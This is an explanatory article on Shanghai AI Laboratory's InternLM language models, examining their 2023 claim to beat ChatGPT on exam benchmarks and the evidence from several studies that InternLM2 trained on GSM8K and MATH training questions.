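# InternLM's benchmark claims and the question of data contamination

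## InternLM and the 2023 claim that it beat ChatGPT

InternLM is a series of large language models from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed Chinese research institute. Such models learn to predict text from vast amounts of it, and can then answer questions and hold conversations. The laboratory and SenseTime, one of China's biggest AI companies, developed the first model with the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. In June 2023 they presented it in a technical report, the InternLM Team's *InternLM* (2023), and claimed that it beat OpenAI's ChatGPT on exams designed for humans.

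Readers had little evidence for the claim besides the developers' word. The team that trained InternLM also ran most of the tests, and exam questions circulate on the web, where most of the training text came from.

### The models

The first InternLM had 104 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its makers trained it on 1.6 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Xinmin Weekly (2023) reported that within a month they had increased the amount of text it could take in at once from about 2,000 tokens to 8,000, and had raised its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, from 62.9 to 73.2. In August SenseTime (2023) announced a successor with 123 billion parameters.

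The laboratory also released smaller models for free, with weights anyone can download and run. A 7-billion-parameter model came out in July 2023 and a 20-billion-parameter model on 20 September. Each came as a base model, pretrained only on raw text, and as a chat model, the same network trained further to converse and follow instructions. According to InternLM's release notes, InternLM2 followed on 17 January 2024, again with 7 and 20 billion parameters, and InternLM2.5 in July and August 2024.

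InternLM3 came out in early 2025. The laboratory then turned to models for scientific work under the shorter name Intern. It launched Intern-S1 in July 2025 (TMTPost, *Shanghai AI Lab Releases and Open-Sources the First Multimodal Foundation Model*, 2025) and the trillion-parameter Intern-S1-Pro on 4 February 2026 (Shanghai government, *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model*, 2026). By September 2026, its newest models were Intern-S2 and Atria Dawn Preview. *六款大模型上线国家超算互联网AI社区* (Zhao, 2026) described their arrival on China's national supercomputing platform that month.

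Some of these recent models are built on other companies' models. Atria Dawn Preview builds on GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, and vLLM's user guide *Intern-S2-Preview* describes an early Intern-S2 as a further-trained version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5. Any test questions in the original model's training data carry over to the new model, so a suspicious score would no longer point to the laboratory's own data. This complication does not affect the 2023 and 2024 models.

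### What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. The score depends on how testers ask the questions. In few-shot prompting, they put a few solved examples before each question to show the format and the kind of answer they want. A test with five examples is called "5-shot", and a test with none is called "zero-shot". Testers may also ask the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, which is called chain-of-thought.

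The choice of problems and prompt can affect a score as much as the difference between two rival models. The June 2023 InternLM scored 4.5 on one set of competition mathematics problems with no examples and no written reasoning. It scored 14.9 on another set with four worked examples in the prompt.

Many benchmarks have a training split, which developers can train on, and a test split, which is reserved for scoring. For most benchmarks, anyone can download both. Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It can happen without any intent to cheat, because a developer who collects a large part of the web will collect some test questions too.

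Training on a benchmark's training split is like practicing on past exams. The score may overstate how well the model handles problems of another style, but the model still has to solve the test questions. If the test split was also in the training data, the model may only have to recall the answers.

The effect of contamination on a score is easy to estimate in an idealised case. Suppose a model can solve a share *p* of questions it has never seen, and has memorised the answers to a share *c* of the test. If the memorised questions are no easier or harder than the rest, it will score *p* + *c*(1 − *p*). A model that can solve half of all unseen questions would score 55% after memorising a tenth of the test. Real memorisation is patchier. A question may appear in the training data without its answer, or appear only once among a trillion tokens and not be memorised.

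### The scores of June 2023

The InternLM Team chose four collections of exam questions. MMLU has 57 multiple-choice tasks based on American exams, in subjects from elementary mathematics to law. AGIEval, from Microsoft Research, mixes the Chinese college entrance exam (the Gaokao) with American admission tests such as the SAT and the LSAT, Chinese exams for lawyers and civil servants, and mathematics competitions. C-Eval covers 52 subjects in Chinese, with nearly 14,000 questions from middle-school to professional level. GAOKAO-Bench contains only Gaokao questions.

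| Exam | InternLM (104B) | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.2 | 67.3 | 86.4 |
| AGIEval | 49.2 | 42.9 | 56.4 |
| C-Eval | 62.7 | 54.4 | 68.7 |
| GAOKAO-Bench | 65.6 | 51.3 | no figure |

The developers wrote in their summary that InternLM "exceeds ChatGPT" on these exams. On MMLU, the only collection without Chinese exams, the two models were effectively tied, with ChatGPT a tenth of a point ahead. InternLM led on the other three, and the developers reported those leads as relative gains of 14.7%, 15.2% and 27.9%. In exam points, the leads were 6.3, 8.3 and 14.3, and they were larger on collections with a greater share of Chinese material.

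The team acknowledged that "there is still a significant gap from GPT-4", OpenAI's stronger model at the time. It attributed the gap partly to InternLM's short context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The team named long articles, complex reasoning, mathematics and long conversations as weak points.

### How the team made the comparison

The InternLM Team tested its own model but took the ChatGPT and GPT-4 scores from published papers. This was common practice and saves money, but the two sets of scores come from different people who used different prompts and different rules for reading answers. Those differences make a gap of a tenth of a point on MMLU meaningless, though it is harder to attribute a lead of 14 points to them.

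The team also described two ways of scoring. In one, the model writes an answer. In the other, the testers compute the probability the model assigns to each option and count the most probable as its choice, so the model does not have to state an answer in the required format. The report does not make clear which method the team used for each exam.

C-Eval was the one benchmark that InternLM's developers did not score themselves. The answers to its test questions are withheld, so developers have to submit their model's responses to the official server. This prevents them from marking generously, but contamination is still possible because the questions are public and many come from exams whose answers appear elsewhere.

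The InternLM report is inconsistent about how the model was tested on C-Eval. A table of settings lists the test as 5-shot, while the text describes it as zero-shot. If the text is right, InternLM probably faced the harder condition, since examples usually help, and the error would not make its score look better. The report also gives the MMLU score of GLM-130B, an older Chinese model, as 44.8 in one table and 45.7 in another, and AGIEval has 19 parts in the text but 21 rows in the results. The developers disclosed in a footnote that InternLM had helped write the manuscript, including most of the tables in the evaluation chapter. None of this overturns the main scores, but it suggests that nobody checked the report very closely.

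InternLM's largest lead was on GAOKAO-Bench, the narrowest of the tests. The team reasonably left out the benchmark's written-answer questions because marking them involves judgement. The 65.6 is therefore a score on only the multiple-choice part of the Gaokao. The developers noted that ChatGPT remained better within that part at English reading comprehension and at one kind of English gap-filling exercise.

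The developers wrote that InternLM and ChatGPT performed comparably on academic benchmarks other than the exams, each winning on some. But the tables give a ChatGPT score for only one of these benchmarks, RACE, a set of English reading exams for Chinese schoolchildren. InternLM won by about seven points on the middle-school part and nearly eight on the high-school part. The developers explained that nobody had published ChatGPT results for some benchmarks. For mathematics and coding, they compared InternLM with Meta's LLaMA-65B and Google's PaLM-540B. It beat both, scoring 62.9 on GSM8K and 28.1 on HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks.

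The laboratory later filled the gap in its model card for InternLM2. A copy hosted by Ctyun lists ChatGPT at 78.2 on GSM8K and 73.2 on HumanEval, well above the 2023 InternLM on both. OpenAI updated ChatGPT over those months and the test settings may differ, so these figures don't establish how the two would have compared in June 2023. But they do make it risky to conclude from the exam result that InternLM was better than ChatGPT overall.

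In its interim results in August 2023, SenseTime described InternLM as "the first base model with comprehensive capabilities to surpass GPT-3.5-turbo", the model behind ChatGPT. This overstated the findings in the developers' own report, which supports a lead on three exam collections and a tie on the fourth.

### AGIEval row by row

AGIEval shows best where the lead came from, because the team printed every row. Nine of the 21 rows are Gaokao subjects. Averages computed from the rows give this picture:

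| AGIEval rows | InternLM | ChatGPT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 | 49.2 | 42.9 | +6.3 |
| Nine Gaokao rows | 57.3 | 45.8 | +11.5 |
| Other twelve rows | 43.1 | 40.7 | +2.4 |
| Five mathematics rows (from both groups) | 20.4 | 29.0 | −8.6 |

Nearly four fifths of InternLM's total advantage comes from the nine Gaokao rows. It scored 69.5 on Gaokao Chinese against ChatGPT's 39.0, and 81.7 on history against 59.7. It also beat GPT-4 on six of the nine, including physics, chemistry and biology.

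ChatGPT led on six of the 21 rows, including all five mathematics rows. The widest gap was on the competition problems that AGIEval labels MATH, where InternLM scored 4.5 and ChatGPT scored 26.4. On the Gaokao's fill-in mathematics questions, InternLM scored 0 and ChatGPT scored 7.6. Both rows require the model to produce an answer without options to choose from, so the restriction of GAOKAO-Bench to multiple-choice questions seems more important than the team's brief mention of it suggests.

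The MATH row lowers InternLM's small lead on the twelve other rows, which would be 4.6 points without it. InternLM also did well on parts of the American law-school test, which is unrelated to China or its exams, scoring 66.9 against 52.6 on logical reasoning. So the model had real strength in reading and verbal reasoning, a much larger advantage on Chinese school subjects, and poor mathematics.

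AGIEval also asks the SAT's English reading questions without the passage, and that row bears more directly on contamination. InternLM answered 53.9% correctly, more than GPT-4 (51.0%), LLaMA-65B (47.6%) or ChatGPT (44.2%). Blind guessing among four options would give about 25%. A model that had memorised the test could score this well, but a good reader can often spot the likeliest option without the text. Since LLaMA-65B also scored well above chance, the row does little to distinguish InternLM from the other models.

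### What the team did about test questions in the training data

Web pages made up 75.1% of the training text, and the rest included books, code, academic papers and encyclopedias. The InternLM Team sorted the documents by language, removed irrelevant or poor text with hand-written rules, used a small language model to pick out high-quality documents, and deleted duplicates. None of these four cleaning stages compared the text with benchmark questions. Deleting duplicates makes a model less likely to memorise an exam paper, but it leaves one copy in the training text. The quality filter may well have kept such papers, since a tidy page of questions with worked answers looks like good text.

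The developers later fine-tuned the model on about 5 million prompts and responses, but did not specify which published datasets, if any, these included. It is therefore unknown whether the fine-tuning data contained the training splits of RACE or GSM8K, or any test questions. The InternLM report contains no contamination test. The laboratory first published one for the model's successor, in Cai, Cao, Chen and colleagues' *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024).

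By the formula above, a model with exactly ChatGPT's ability would match InternLM's 2023 score on each benchmark if it had memorised about 11% of the questions in AGIEval, 18% in C-Eval and 29% in GAOKAO-Bench. Leakage of 11% is plausible for AGIEval, because past papers for its exams are widely available on the Chinese web. The GAOKAO-Bench figure would take large-scale leakage, so a good part of InternLM's lead there seems more likely to have come from knowledge of the Chinese syllabus. ChatGPT's scores carry the same uncertainty, because OpenAI had not disclosed its training data either.

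### The missing weights and the early reactions

Outsiders with access to the model could have settled some of this by repeating the exams under a single set of conditions, trying newly written questions, or measuring whether it predicted the text of the test questions suspiciously well. The last check requires the weights or at least the model's probabilities.

The laboratory appears never to have released the 104-billion-parameter model. At the launch, The Decoder's *With "InternLM", China enters the race for large language models* noted that only technical documentation was available. The project page, preserved in Ecosyste.ms' *InternLM*, offers a PDF but no weights. Metadata from Ecosyste.ms show that the developers last changed the page's contents on 7 June 2023, the date that Liu (2024), in *SenseTime, Shanghai AI Lab Debut New-Generation LLM*, gives for the model's release. When SenseTime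 listed in August what the partners had opened to the public, it named the 7-billion-parameter model. By then the large model had become the basis of SenseChat 2.0, the company's commercial chatbot. Users could talk to SenseChat, but this was a poor way to check the underlying model's exam scores.

Early reactions were favorable, with reservations. The Decoder put InternLM "at ChatGPT level" on the exams, a more modest claim than the developers' own and probably a fairer one. *InternLM*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, called the results very impressive but asked for "independent verification", which never became possible for the 104-billion-parameter model.

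Another early commentator had a gut feeling that the developers had tuned the model very specifically for standardised tests, especially Chinese ones, and pointed to its consistently bad mathematics. The only evidence for this was the published scores, which are equally consistent with the team having trained on far more Chinese text than OpenAI did, or having openly trained the model on published training questions.

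The small open model shows the same pattern. The model card for the 7-billion-parameter version lists the chat model at 42.5 on AGIEval, close to the 42.9 that the 2023 report lists for ChatGPT, but at only 50.8 on MMLU, more than 16 points behind ChatGPT. Other Chinese models show the pattern too. On the same card, ChatGLM2-6B, from Tsinghua University and Zhipu, scores slightly below the American model Vicuna-7B on MMLU (46.0 against 47.3) but far above it on AGIEval (39.0 against 26.4). Whatever helped InternLM on Chinese exams, whether language, practice or leaked questions, helped other Chinese models too.

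## The contamination test in the InternLM2 report

The evidence is better for InternLM2, the 2024 successor to InternLM. The laboratory released each base model in two versions, one from before and one from after the training phase most likely to have included benchmark questions. In March 2024 the developers also published a contamination test of both versions, but only on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems.

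### Enhancement training

The developers pretrained InternLM2 on 2.0 to 2.6 trillion tokens, depending on model size. According to the *InternLM2 Technical Report*, about 99% of the training steps used general text and code, at first in short passages and later partly in long ones. The last 1% or so was "capability specific enhancement training", or enhancement training for short. Good examples of reasoning and mathematics are rare in ordinary web text, so the team gathered 24.4 billion tokens of them and concentrated them in this stage.

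Nearly two thirds of this dataset, 16.0 billion tokens, was text on science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Another 2.2 billion tokens came from other special domains, and the developers described the remaining 6.3 billion only as "selected high quality data". They drew partly on open datasets from Hugging Face, a site for sharing data and models, but did not say which ones. GSM8K's training split is available there. The team also lowered the learning rate and batch size, two settings that control how training adjusts a model, to make the models fit this material well.

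The developers wrote that they had filtered out data related to test sets, but didn't explain how. They were more specific about InternLM2-Math, a sister model that also started from InternLM2-Base. Its model card (InternLM, 2024) lists two methods: MinHash, which finds texts that share many short sequences of words, and a search for exact matches of numbers. Matching numbers can catch a reworded problem, since rewording usually doesn't change them. The team may have used the same methods for InternLM2. Their statement about InternLM2 covers only test questions, so the dataset may have included training splits, which the developers had no obvious reason to remove.

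### Mathematics before and after

The version from before this phase is called InternLM2-Base and the version from after it InternLM2. Despite the names, both are base models rather than chat models. The developers gave these mathematics scores:

| Benchmark | 7B before | 7B after | Gain | 20B before | 20B after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 36.0 | 70.8 | +34.8 | 54.3 | 76.1 | +21.8 |
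| MATH | 8.9 | 20.2 | +11.3 | 13.6 | 25.5 | +11.9 |
| TheoremQA | 2.6 | 10.5 | +7.9 | 3.3 | 13.5 | +10.2 |
| MathBench, Chinese | 14.2 | 37.4 | +23.2 | 27.0 | 38.7 | +11.7 |
| MathBench, English | 18.5 | 33.9 | +15.4 | 26.8 | 36.9 | +10.1 |

Targeted practice can raise a score by about 35 points, even though a gain that large from 1% of the training looks suspicious. *Skywork* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company Kunlun, describes training an early version of the model on just 1 billion tokens of exercises and solutions. Its GSM8K score rose from 6.9 to 40.7, and its score on the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval rose from 28.3 to 50.8, but it became worse at predicting ordinary English and Chinese web text.

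The other benchmarks help show whether InternLM2 learned mathematics or only GSM8K. MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems, is of limited use because its published training split may also have been in the data. TheoremQA is more informative because its 800 university-level questions require theorems from mathematics, physics, engineering and finance, and look nothing like grade-school word problems. MathBench, which has 3,709 questions in Chinese and English, was new at the time, so it had had less chance to spread across the web, although some of its questions could be older than the benchmark.

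Memorised test questions would probably not have produced gains this broad. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) pretrained small models on data that contained copies of the MATH test questions. The models lost their advantage when the problems were reworded or given different numbers. The largest model had 344 million parameters, a twentieth the size of InternLM2-7B, and bigger models may generalise better from what they memorise. Still, a leak of GSM8K's test split is a poor explanation for a higher score on TheoremQA. Either the InternLM2 models improved at mathematics or several benchmarks leaked at once, and the first seems more likely.

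The enhanced 7B model gained 25 points on the programming test HumanEval but lost 2.3 on MBPP, another set of simple programming problems. The developers' statement that the enhanced model "consistently outperforms its counterpart" is therefore too strong.

### How the three-loss test works

The test uses loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. At each token, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

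loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*(token *i*, given all earlier tokens)

Here *N* is the number of tokens. Loss is lower for a text that the model has seen before, but also for a text that is simply easy to predict, so one loss alone proves little. The developers compared three. They joined each GSM8K question to its worked answer and measured the average loss on the training split, on the test split, and on a reference set. The reference set consists of problems in the style of GSM8K that GPT-4 wrote, which makes them too new for the model to have trained on. Two differences then serve as the indicators:

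Delta 1 = test loss − reference loss

Delta 2 = test loss − training loss

If a model has seen none of the three sets, the losses should be about equal and both differences close to zero. A model that has trained on the test questions should have a lower loss on them than on the new ones, which makes Delta 1 negative. Training on the training split makes Delta 2 positive. If a model gets better at mathematical text in general, all three losses should fall together and the differences should stay roughly the same.

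Wei and colleagues introduced this method in the Skywork report in October 2023. The InternLM2 developers describe it in nearly the same words as the caption of the Skywork table, but don't cite Skywork there. *Data Contamination Assessment*, a guide to the OpenCompass evaluation software, does credit Skywork. Shanghai AI Laboratory runs OpenCompass, and the InternLM2 team used it for its tests. The software reuses Skywork's reference set, and the guide's sample losses for Qwen-7B, Qwen-14B, Baichuan2-13B and ChatGLM3-6B exactly match those in the InternLM2 report, so the team almost certainly used the same set.

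Wei and colleagues had already tested two of the first InternLM models. The 7B model had a Delta 1 of −0.06 and a Delta 2 of 0.09, and the 20B model had 0.01 and 0.11. They didn't list either among the models they suspected of heavy training on GSM8K's training split or similar data. But models with no sign of exposure had a Delta 2 of about −0.01, so the first InternLM models may have been trained on a little of this material.

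### The results for InternLM2

These are the losses for InternLM2 and four of the models that the developers tested alongside it:

| Model | Reference loss | Test loss | Training loss | Delta 1 | Delta 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B-Base | 1.64 | 1.73 | 1.75 | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| InternLM2-7B | 1.46 | 1.48 | 1.14 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| InternLM2-20B-Base | 1.58 | 1.66 | 1.67 | 0.08 | −0.01 |
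| InternLM2-20B | 1.48 | 1.52 | 1.17 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Llama2-7B | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Llama2-13B | 1.45 | 1.42 | 1.42 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| Baichuan2-13B-Base | 1.19 | 1.13 | 0.76 | −0.06 | 0.37 |
| Qwen-14B | 1.27 | 1.15 | 0.50 | −0.12 | 0.65 |

Before enhancement training, the 7B model predicted the training and test questions about equally well. Afterwards, its loss had fallen by 0.25 on the test split, 0.18 on the reference set and 0.61 on the training split. The probability it typically assigned to the correct next token rose from about 17% to 32% on the training split, but only from 18% to 23% on the test split. The 20B model showed a similar pattern, with its loss falling by 0.14 on the test split, 0.10 on the reference set and 0.50 on the training split.

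The rise in Delta 2 is strong evidence that the enhancement data contained GSM8K's training split or close derivatives of it, such as reworded versions of its questions. The value of 0.34 is far outside the range of −0.02 to 0 for the seven models in the developers' full table without this sign. Because the laboratory released both versions, it is also clear that the exposure happened during enhancement training.

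Delta 1 gives little sign that the InternLM2 models had seen the test split. It was positive for both sizes of InternLM2, but −0.06 for Baichuan2-13B and −0.12 for Alibaba's Qwen-14B. Baichuan2-13B shows about as much exposure to the training split as InternLM2, and Qwen-14B shows much more. Meta's Llama2 models show no clear exposure to either split. The InternLM2 developers shaded the outliers in their table but drew no conclusions about any model, including their own. Outside tests in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024) and *ConStat* (2024) broadly support this reading of InternLM2.

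The losses are a poor guide to mathematical skill. InternLM2-7B and Llama2-7B have almost the same test loss, but InternLM2-7B scores 70.8 on GSM8K and Llama2-7B scores 16.2. Models divide text into tokens differently, which changes the average loss per token, so only differences between the same model's losses are very informative.

### How much test leakage the figures could hide

Delta 1 fell during enhancement training, by 0.07 for the 7B model and 0.04 for the 20B. If leaked test questions caused this, their share can be estimated. Suppose the fall in the 7B model's reference loss, 0.18, measures its general improvement. Its training loss fell by 0.43 more than that, which would be the effect of exposure, and its test loss fell by 0.07 more. If about 16% of the test questions had received the same exposure as the training split, that would explain the 0.07. The same calculation gives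 10% for the 20B model.

Even this would account for only a small part of the increase in scores. If the 7B model had memorised the answers to 16% of the test and solved the rest without memorised answers, its score without the leak would be about 65 instead of 70.8. The 20B model would score about 73 instead of 76.1. Both would still be far above their scores before enhancement training.

There may have been no leak. People wrote both official splits, while GPT-4 wrote the reference set, so exposure to the training split should make the wording of the test split easier to predict than GPT-4's imitation of it. But the estimate would be too low if the enhancement data included many problems written by GPT-4, because these would also have lowered the reference loss.

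The reference set is the weakest part of the method. Nobody can be sure that GPT-4's problems are exactly as predictable as the real ones, and they were easier for the InternLM2-Base models to predict. Delta 1 also depends on how testers measure it. For Qwen-7B, Skywork's researchers obtained −0.03 and the InternLM2 team 0.13. For the first InternLM-7B, the value was −0.06 in Skywork's test and 0.01 in the sample output from OpenCompass. Delta 2 varied less, at 0.09 and 0.06 for InternLM-7B and 0.11 in both tests for InternLM-20B. The finding about the training split is therefore much more reliable than the one about the test split. The developers gave no error bars for either.

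The developers also applied the test only to GSM8K, so it provides no direct evidence about MATH, the programming benchmarks or the Chinese exams on which the 2023 claim depended. It doesn't cover the chat models either. The fine-tuned models scored elsewhere in the InternLM2 report start from InternLM2-Base, so they were trained on 10 million instruction examples, including some mathematical problems, without the enhancement training. This raised the 7B model's GSM8K score from 36.0 to 68.8. The developers didn't publish the three losses for that model, so its exposure to either split is unknown.

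### Whether training on a training split is fair

Researchers usually treat the two splits differently. In *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026), the "clean" model had trained on 660 questions from GSM8K's training split, and the "contaminated" model was the same model after further training on 660 of the 1,319 test questions. By this convention, what the three-loss test found in InternLM2 is not contamination.

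There is a good case for training on a benchmark's training split, which exists for this purpose. A model that has practised word problems is also more useful to someone who needs them solved. Wei and colleagues argued that such exercises are a form of human knowledge that a general-purpose model should absorb. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) wrote that using knowledge of a test's tasks during training is "not a malpractice" and may be unavoidable.

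Comparisons between models can mislead when some have seen more examples of a task in training than others. *Task Contamination* (2023) gave an early warning of this. It searched the fine-tuning data of Vicuna and Alpaca, two models built on Meta's LLaMA, for examples of a task about whether one sentence follows from another. It found 33 in Vicuna's data and none in Alpaca's. Vicuna had improved on LLaMA by 10.6% at this task and Alpaca by 3.1%. The two datasets differed in other ways, so the examples may not explain the whole gap, but they make it hard to treat Vicuna's result as a test of a model that had not seen the task.

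Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured the effect on a larger scale. Among 56 base models, those trained after November 2023 scored 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones with the same amount of pretraining computation. When the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same set of about 600,000 mathematics examples, the gap shrank to half a point, so most of the apparent progress had come from training on similar problems. They propose fine-tuning all models on the same task data before comparing them. However, *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) points out that the choice of fine-tuning data can substantially change the results on reasoning tasks.

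The InternLM2 developers made one such comparison by fine-tuning both versions of the 7B model. The average reasoning score was 69.3 for InternLM2-Base and 75.2 for InternLM2. Some of the benefit of enhancement training therefore remained after fine-tuning, although the 5.9-point gap was much smaller than the 35-point gap on GSM8K.

Other laboratories have handled training splits more openly. Meta kept the training sets of common benchmarks out of the last phase of training for Llama 3 to measure how well the models handled tasks without training on those sets in that phase. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that, in a separate trial, adding the GSM8K and MATH training sets improved an 8-billion-parameter model by 24.0% and 6.4% on held-out questions. The gain was negligible for the largest, 405-billion-parameter model. OpenAI included training data from both benchmarks in GPT-4's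 training and disclosed this in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It advised readers to treat the GSM8K score as "something in-between true few-shot transfer and full benchmark-specific tuning".

InternLM2's developers gave no such advice. They published losses from which a careful reader can infer the exposure and released the checkpoints needed to measure its effect, which is more than many developers do. But they reported the GSM8K score as an ordinary result with four examples in the prompt, and praised the model's "powerful basic arithmetic capability" when it beat its rivals. One of those rivals, Mistral-7B from the French company Mistral, showed no exposure to the training split and scored 47.5, which was 11.5 points above InternLM2-7B-Base and 23.3 below InternLM2-7B. Training on the benchmark's practice questions probably contributed to that reversal, and the developers should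 have said so beside the scores.

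## What other researchers found about leakage in InternLM and other Chinese models

Other researchers confirmed that InternLM2 had trained on GSM8K's training questions, and found that it had also trained on those from MATH, a collection of competition problems. They found no clear sign that the model had memorised test questions. The evidence on the first InternLM-7B is more ambiguous.

### Original and paraphrased questions

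*Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, by Xu, Wang and colleagues, is the most detailed test. It appeared in April 2024, a month after the InternLM2 report, and examined 31 models, six of them from the InternLM series. The study was not fully independent, because all four authors worked at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which helped develop the first InternLM, and one also listed Shanghai AI Laboratory as an affiliation. But the results reflected poorly on the laboratory's models, so favoritism is not much of a concern.

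The researchers had ChatGPT paraphrase the questions and worked solutions of GSM8K and MATH, three times each. A model that has trained on the original text should predict it better than the paraphrase. They measured this in two ways:

- Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The researchers calculated it only on the solutions.
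- For 5-gram accuracy, they cut each text off at five points, had the model continue, and counted how often its next five tokens exactly matched the original.

For each split, they then calculated how much worse the model did on the paraphrase. With perplexity, this wording gap is:

wording gap = 100 × (paraphrase perplexity − original perplexity) / original perplexity

The train-minus-test score is the wording gap on the training split minus the gap on the test split. Subtracting cancels any effect of ChatGPT's odd wording that is equal on both splits. A high score suggests that the model was trained on the training split. A score near zero means that the model saw neither split, or saw both to a similar extent.

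These are the wording gaps in percent for the six InternLM models and three others:

| Model | GSM8K training | GSM8K test | MATH training | MATH test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B-Base | −3 | −2 | 13 | 14 |
| InternLM2-7B | 90 | 25 | 65 | 20 |
| InternLM2-20B-Base | −3 | −2 | 12 | 13 |
| InternLM2-20B | 90 | 22 | 94 | 22 |
| InternLM-7B | 29 | 25 | 21 | 15 |
| InternLM-20B | 34 | 18 | 23 | 19 |
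| Qwen-14B | 63 | 36 | 90 | 70 |
| Aquila2-34B | 87 | 48 | 111 | 41 |
| Mistral-7B | 0 | 1 | 12 | 13 |

Before enhancement training, InternLM2's gaps were about the same on both splits and close to Mistral-7B's. Afterwards, they were far larger on the training splits. On GSM8K, this different method confirms the result of the developers' own three-loss test.

The result for MATH is new because the developers had not tested that benchmark for leakage. During enhancement training, the 20B model's perplexity on MATH's training solutions fell from 2.49 to 1.24, meaning it then typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 81%. Its perplexity on the test solutions rose only slightly, from 2.45 to 2.51. So the gains of 11 to 12 points on MATH in the InternLM2 report also followed training on problems from the benchmark's own training set, or on close derivatives of them.

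The two enhanced models had the third and fourth highest train-minus-test scores for 5-gram accuracy on GSM8K, and the first and third highest on MATH. InternLM2-7B-Base had the lowest GSM8K score of all 31 models. The researchers suspected that about half of the models had used training questions. They wrote that their score "does not imply cheating", and objected mainly to the lack of documentation. They asked developers to publish a "Benchmark Transparency Card" with each model, stating which benchmark splits it had trained on.

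### Whether the test questions leaked too

InternLM2's wording gap also grew on the test splits, though much less. On GSM8K it rose from −2% to between 22% and 25%. This could mean that some test questions leaked, but a model trained on the training split also adapts to the way the test questions are written.

An experiment in the same study shows roughly how large this side effect can be. The researchers trained Mistral-7B on 1,000 GSM8K questions for 20 passes, then tested it on 1,000 others it had not seen. The wording gap grew by 35 points on the seen questions and by 18 on the unseen ones, about half as much. In the InternLM2 models, the growth on the test split was only 26% to 29% of the growth on the training split. On MATH, the figure was 16% in the experiment and 11% to 12% in InternLM2. Training on the training splits could therefore explain the whole effect. The comparison is rough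 because InternLM2's developers almost certainly didn't train it on 1,000 questions at a time.

The researchers also looked for questions that a model could recite, meaning that it predicted all five 5-grams correctly. InternLM2-20B recited 39 of 3,000 MATH training problems, 4 of 3,000 MATH test problems and none of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions. The 7B model recited 20, 2 and 0, respectively. Alibaba's Qwen-1.8B, a much smaller model, recited 67 MATH training problems and 25 MATH test problems.

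Exact matching can miss even a complete leak. InternLM2 scored zero on GSM8K's test split, but so did Aquila2-34B, which had trained on the entire split. Its developer, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, had disclosed in the documentation that GSM8K data had entered the training by accident. The model seems to have learned the questions in another format. GSM8K marks the final answer with a row of hash signs, but Aquila2-34B wrote "The answer is", so its predictions did not match.

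The wording gap is more helpful because a change of format affects it less. On GSM8K's test split, the gap was 48% for Aquila2-34B and 66% for Aquila2-7B, two to three times the figures for InternLM2. A leak as large as Aquila2's is therefore unlikely in InternLM2, but a small one remains possible.

The results for the first InternLM-7B are harder to interpret. Its wording gap on GSM8K was 29% on the training split and 25% on the test split, so its train-minus-test score was only 4. The researchers warned that a model with a low score may still be contaminated when both gaps are large, because both splits may have leaked. This is the strongest sign of test exposure in any of the six InternLM models, but it is still weak evidence. A model trained on many similar word problems would also predict GSM8K's original wording better than ChatGPT's rewording, and the three-loss tests of the same model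 found little or no sign of test exposure. The result also isn't evidence about the much larger model behind the 2023 claim.

### Scores on new questions

Perplexity shows whether a text is familiar to a model, but not how much that familiarity raises the model's benchmark score. Three researchers in Switzerland tried to measure that increase directly in *ConStat*, published in May 2024. They defined a model as contaminated if its score on a benchmark is higher than its scores on comparable questions would predict, whatever the cause, so their definition covers more than the presence of test questions in the training data.

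They compared each original benchmark with up to three alternatives:

- the same questions, rephrased by GPT-4 Turbo
- about 1,000 new questions that GPT-4 Turbo wrote in the same style
- an existing benchmark that tests the same skill

A drop in score on the rephrased questions would suggest that the model had memorised exact wording, and a drop on the new questions would suggest that it had memorised specific problems. A drop only on the other benchmark would be the weakest evidence of memorisation, since two benchmarks never test quite the same thing.

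The alternative questions may be easier or harder than the original, so the researchers ran 20 reference models on both and fitted a curve that predicts a model's score on the original from its score on the alternatives. In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the alternatives and 72% on the original. The curve predicts 37% on the original, so the estimated inflation is 35 points. The three-loss test does not correct for differences in difficulty.

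The researchers tested four InternLM2 models, namely the 1.8B and 7B models and two 7B mathematics models, InternLM2-Math-Base and InternLM2-Math. They used GSM8K, the science questions of ARC, part of MMLU, and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. None of the four models did significantly better on the original questions than its results on the rephrased or new ones predicted. This is the best available evidence that InternLM2-7B's GSM8K score does not depend on memorised test questions.

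But the method could miss a small leak. The researchers checked it on models they had contaminated on purpose. It detected 98% of those that had memorised specific problems, but missed a version of Microsoft's Phi-2 whose GSM8K score was inflated by about 6 points. On the most suspicious reading of the three-loss figures, a leak would have added about the same amount to InternLM2-7B's score. *ConStat* therefore makes a larger effect unlikely, but doesn't show whether there was a leak of that size. It didn't cover the 20B model.

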